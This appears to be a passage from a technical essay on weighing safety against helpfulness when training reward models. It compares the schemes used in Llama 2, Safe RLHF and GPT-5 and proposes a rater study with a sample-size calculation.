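Raters may not weigh one domain against another consistently. In the jury experiment, seeing a financial case first more than doubled the median award for an injury. In *Safe RLHF*, checkers approved at least 90% of labels when raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, but under 80% when raters gave one overall preference. Some of the rejected overall preferences may reflect reasonable disagreement about how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

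The rate may also depend on how bad things already are. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 people in Britain to choose between a certain life situation and a gamble on a better or worse one. Most were risk-averse, so a step near the bottom of the satisfaction scale was worth more to them than a step near the top. Cooper and colleagues stress that people can perceive the steps of a scale as equal without valuing them equally. Similarly, raters might demand far more helpfulness in exchange for a severe safety failure than a single value of $c$ would predict.

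A developer can check whether raters have a single rate $c$ by estimating it several times, with small and large gaps and with different harm types. If the estimates range from 2 to 3, one rate is a reasonable approximation. If they range from 2 to 20, or change when the safety pair comes first on the screen, raters have no single rate, and averaging the estimates would hide that.

### Combining separate scores

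Developers can also keep the labels separate and train a reward model for each domain. Ji and colleagues found that models trained on separate preferences beat the models they started from more often, on both helpfulness and harmlessness, than models trained on a single overall preference did. The two groups also used different training algorithms, so separating the labels may not explain the whole advantage.

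Training the chat model still requires a single signal. For Llama 2, Meta used the safety score when the prompt was flagged or that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then converted the chosen score to log-odds and standardised it.

The exchange rate between safety and helpfulness changes abruptly at that cutoff. Suppose a response to an unflagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.90. Raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 increases the reward by 4.0 before standardising, but a further increase to 0.99 adds nothing. Meta chose the 0.15 cutoff to filter out unsafe responses. On its safety test set, 89% of the responses below the cutoff were unsafe, but 45% of all the unsafe responses scored above it.

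*Safe RLHF* maximises the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a limit. Training maximises helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm, and raises $\lambda$ when average harm exceeds the limit. One unit of harm therefore cancels out $\lambda$ units of helpfulness. The developer chooses the limit, which determines $\lambda$. This worked better than any of seven fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 100. But because the limit applies to the average, three responses with a harm score of −1 can offset one with a score of 3. Whether that is acceptable depends on the spacing of the harm scores.

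For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied the scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward of $r = h \times s$, with helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ both between 0 and 1. A clear or severe violation has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. For small changes, one unit of safety is worth $h/s$ units of helpfulness:

| Helpfulness | Safety | Helpfulness worth one unit of safety |
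|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Multiplying a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$ doesn't require a common unit, because doubling every safety score would double every reward and leave the order unchanged. But the order does depend on how the safety scores are spaced. Suppose a full answer has $h = 0.9$ and is borderline on safety, while a more general answer has $h = 0.6$ and is fully safe ($s = 1$). If borderline means $s = 0.5$, the general answer gets the higher reward, 0.60 to 0.45. If borderline means $s = 0.7$, the full answer does, 0.63 to 0.60.

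Training on only the direction of each preference doesn't avoid the trade-off either. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during such training, 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start. The model got worse at some comparisons while improving on others, and the training data didn't indicate which mattered more. The number of pairs from each domain and how consistently raters agree on them therefore help determine how much weight each domain gets relative to the other, whether or not the developer intended it.

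### A study of "much better" in both domains

A study could test whether "much better" means the same thing for safety and helpfulness by combining ordinary labels with trade-off questions. Randomly assigning each rater to one domain would balance rating habits between the two groups, but Goff notes that random assignment reveals effects on the underlying quantity only if the treatment doesn't change people's thresholds for choosing a label. The treatment here is the domain, which may well change those thresholds, so it is better to have the same people label both domains.

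Each rater would label a block of safety pairs and a block of helpfulness pairs, with the blocks in random order. Both domains would use the same scale, worded identically, with "about the same" and three strengths of preference in each direction. Several raters would judge each pair, with the two responses shown in random order. All raters would judge the same anchor pairs in each domain, some with small differences between the responses and some with large ones, and would judge a few of them again later. Comparing first blocks with second blocks would show whether seeing one domain changes how people label the other.

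The raters would also answer trade-off questions about pairs from the two domains. Cooper and colleagues randomly varied whether people rated the life situations before or after the gambles. The proposed study should likewise randomize whether raters assign labels before or after answering the trade-off questions, because comparing the domains could change their thresholds.

The labels give thresholds in units of each domain's noise. The trade-off answers give the exchange rate between those units, which puts both sets of thresholds on one scale of importance. Suppose the helpfulness thresholds are 0.4, 1.2 and 2.4. The study could separate these hypotheses:

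| Hypothesis about safety | Safety thresholds from the labels | Exchange rate | Safety thresholds on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 | 1 | 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 |
| Twice the noise | 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 | 2 | 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 |
| All thresholds halved | 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 | 1 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 |
| Uneven shift | 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 | 1 | 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 |
| Same labels, three times the importance | 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 | 3 | 1.2, 3.6, 7.2 |

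Doubling the noise and halving the thresholds produce the same labels, so only the trade-off answers can distinguish them. Those answers also distinguish domains that match from domains where raters use the labels the same way but safety matters three times as much as helpfulness. If the exchange rate is unstable, the study can still detect an uneven shift in the thresholds, because such a shift changes the ratios between them.

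A simulation can determine how many raters the study needs:

1. Choose the smallest difference worth detecting and one hypothesis from the table.
2. Generate raters with their own thresholds, and pairs with a range of gaps like those in a small pilot.
3. Generate the labels and trade-off answers, including some position bias and careless answers.
4. Fit a model for each hypothesis and record which one predicts held-out answers best.
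5. Repeat this a thousand times for each hypothesis, then vary the numbers of raters, pairs and ratings per pair.
6. Choose the cheapest design that identifies the right hypothesis at least 80% of the time and reports a difference no more than 5% of the time when there is none.

A rough formula gives a starting point. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ in the "much better" threshold, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of raters is about

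$$J = \left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2\left(\tau^2 + \frac{2}{m\,p(1-p)}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between raters in how much their threshold changes with the domain, $m$ is the number of labels per rater in each domain, and $p$ is the share of "A much better" labels. Suppose $\delta = 0.2$, which would raise that share from 29% to 33% at a gap of 1.5, and $\tau = 0.5$.

| Labels per rater in each domain | Raters | Total labels in each domain |
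|---|---|---|
| 25 | 126 | 3,150 |
| 50 | 88 | 4,400 |
| 100 | 69 | 6,900 |

The study would need 49 raters even if each one gave unlimited labels, so recruiting more people helps more than collecting more labels from each. The formula assumes the gaps are known, but the study has to estimate them, so the simulation will probably give larger numbers.

The trade-off questions have their own minimum sample size. Cooper and colleagues used two rules of thumb for their choice experiment, which gave minimums of 75 and 125 participants. If doubled noise still can't be distinguished from halved thresholds in the simulated study, more trade-off questions are needed.
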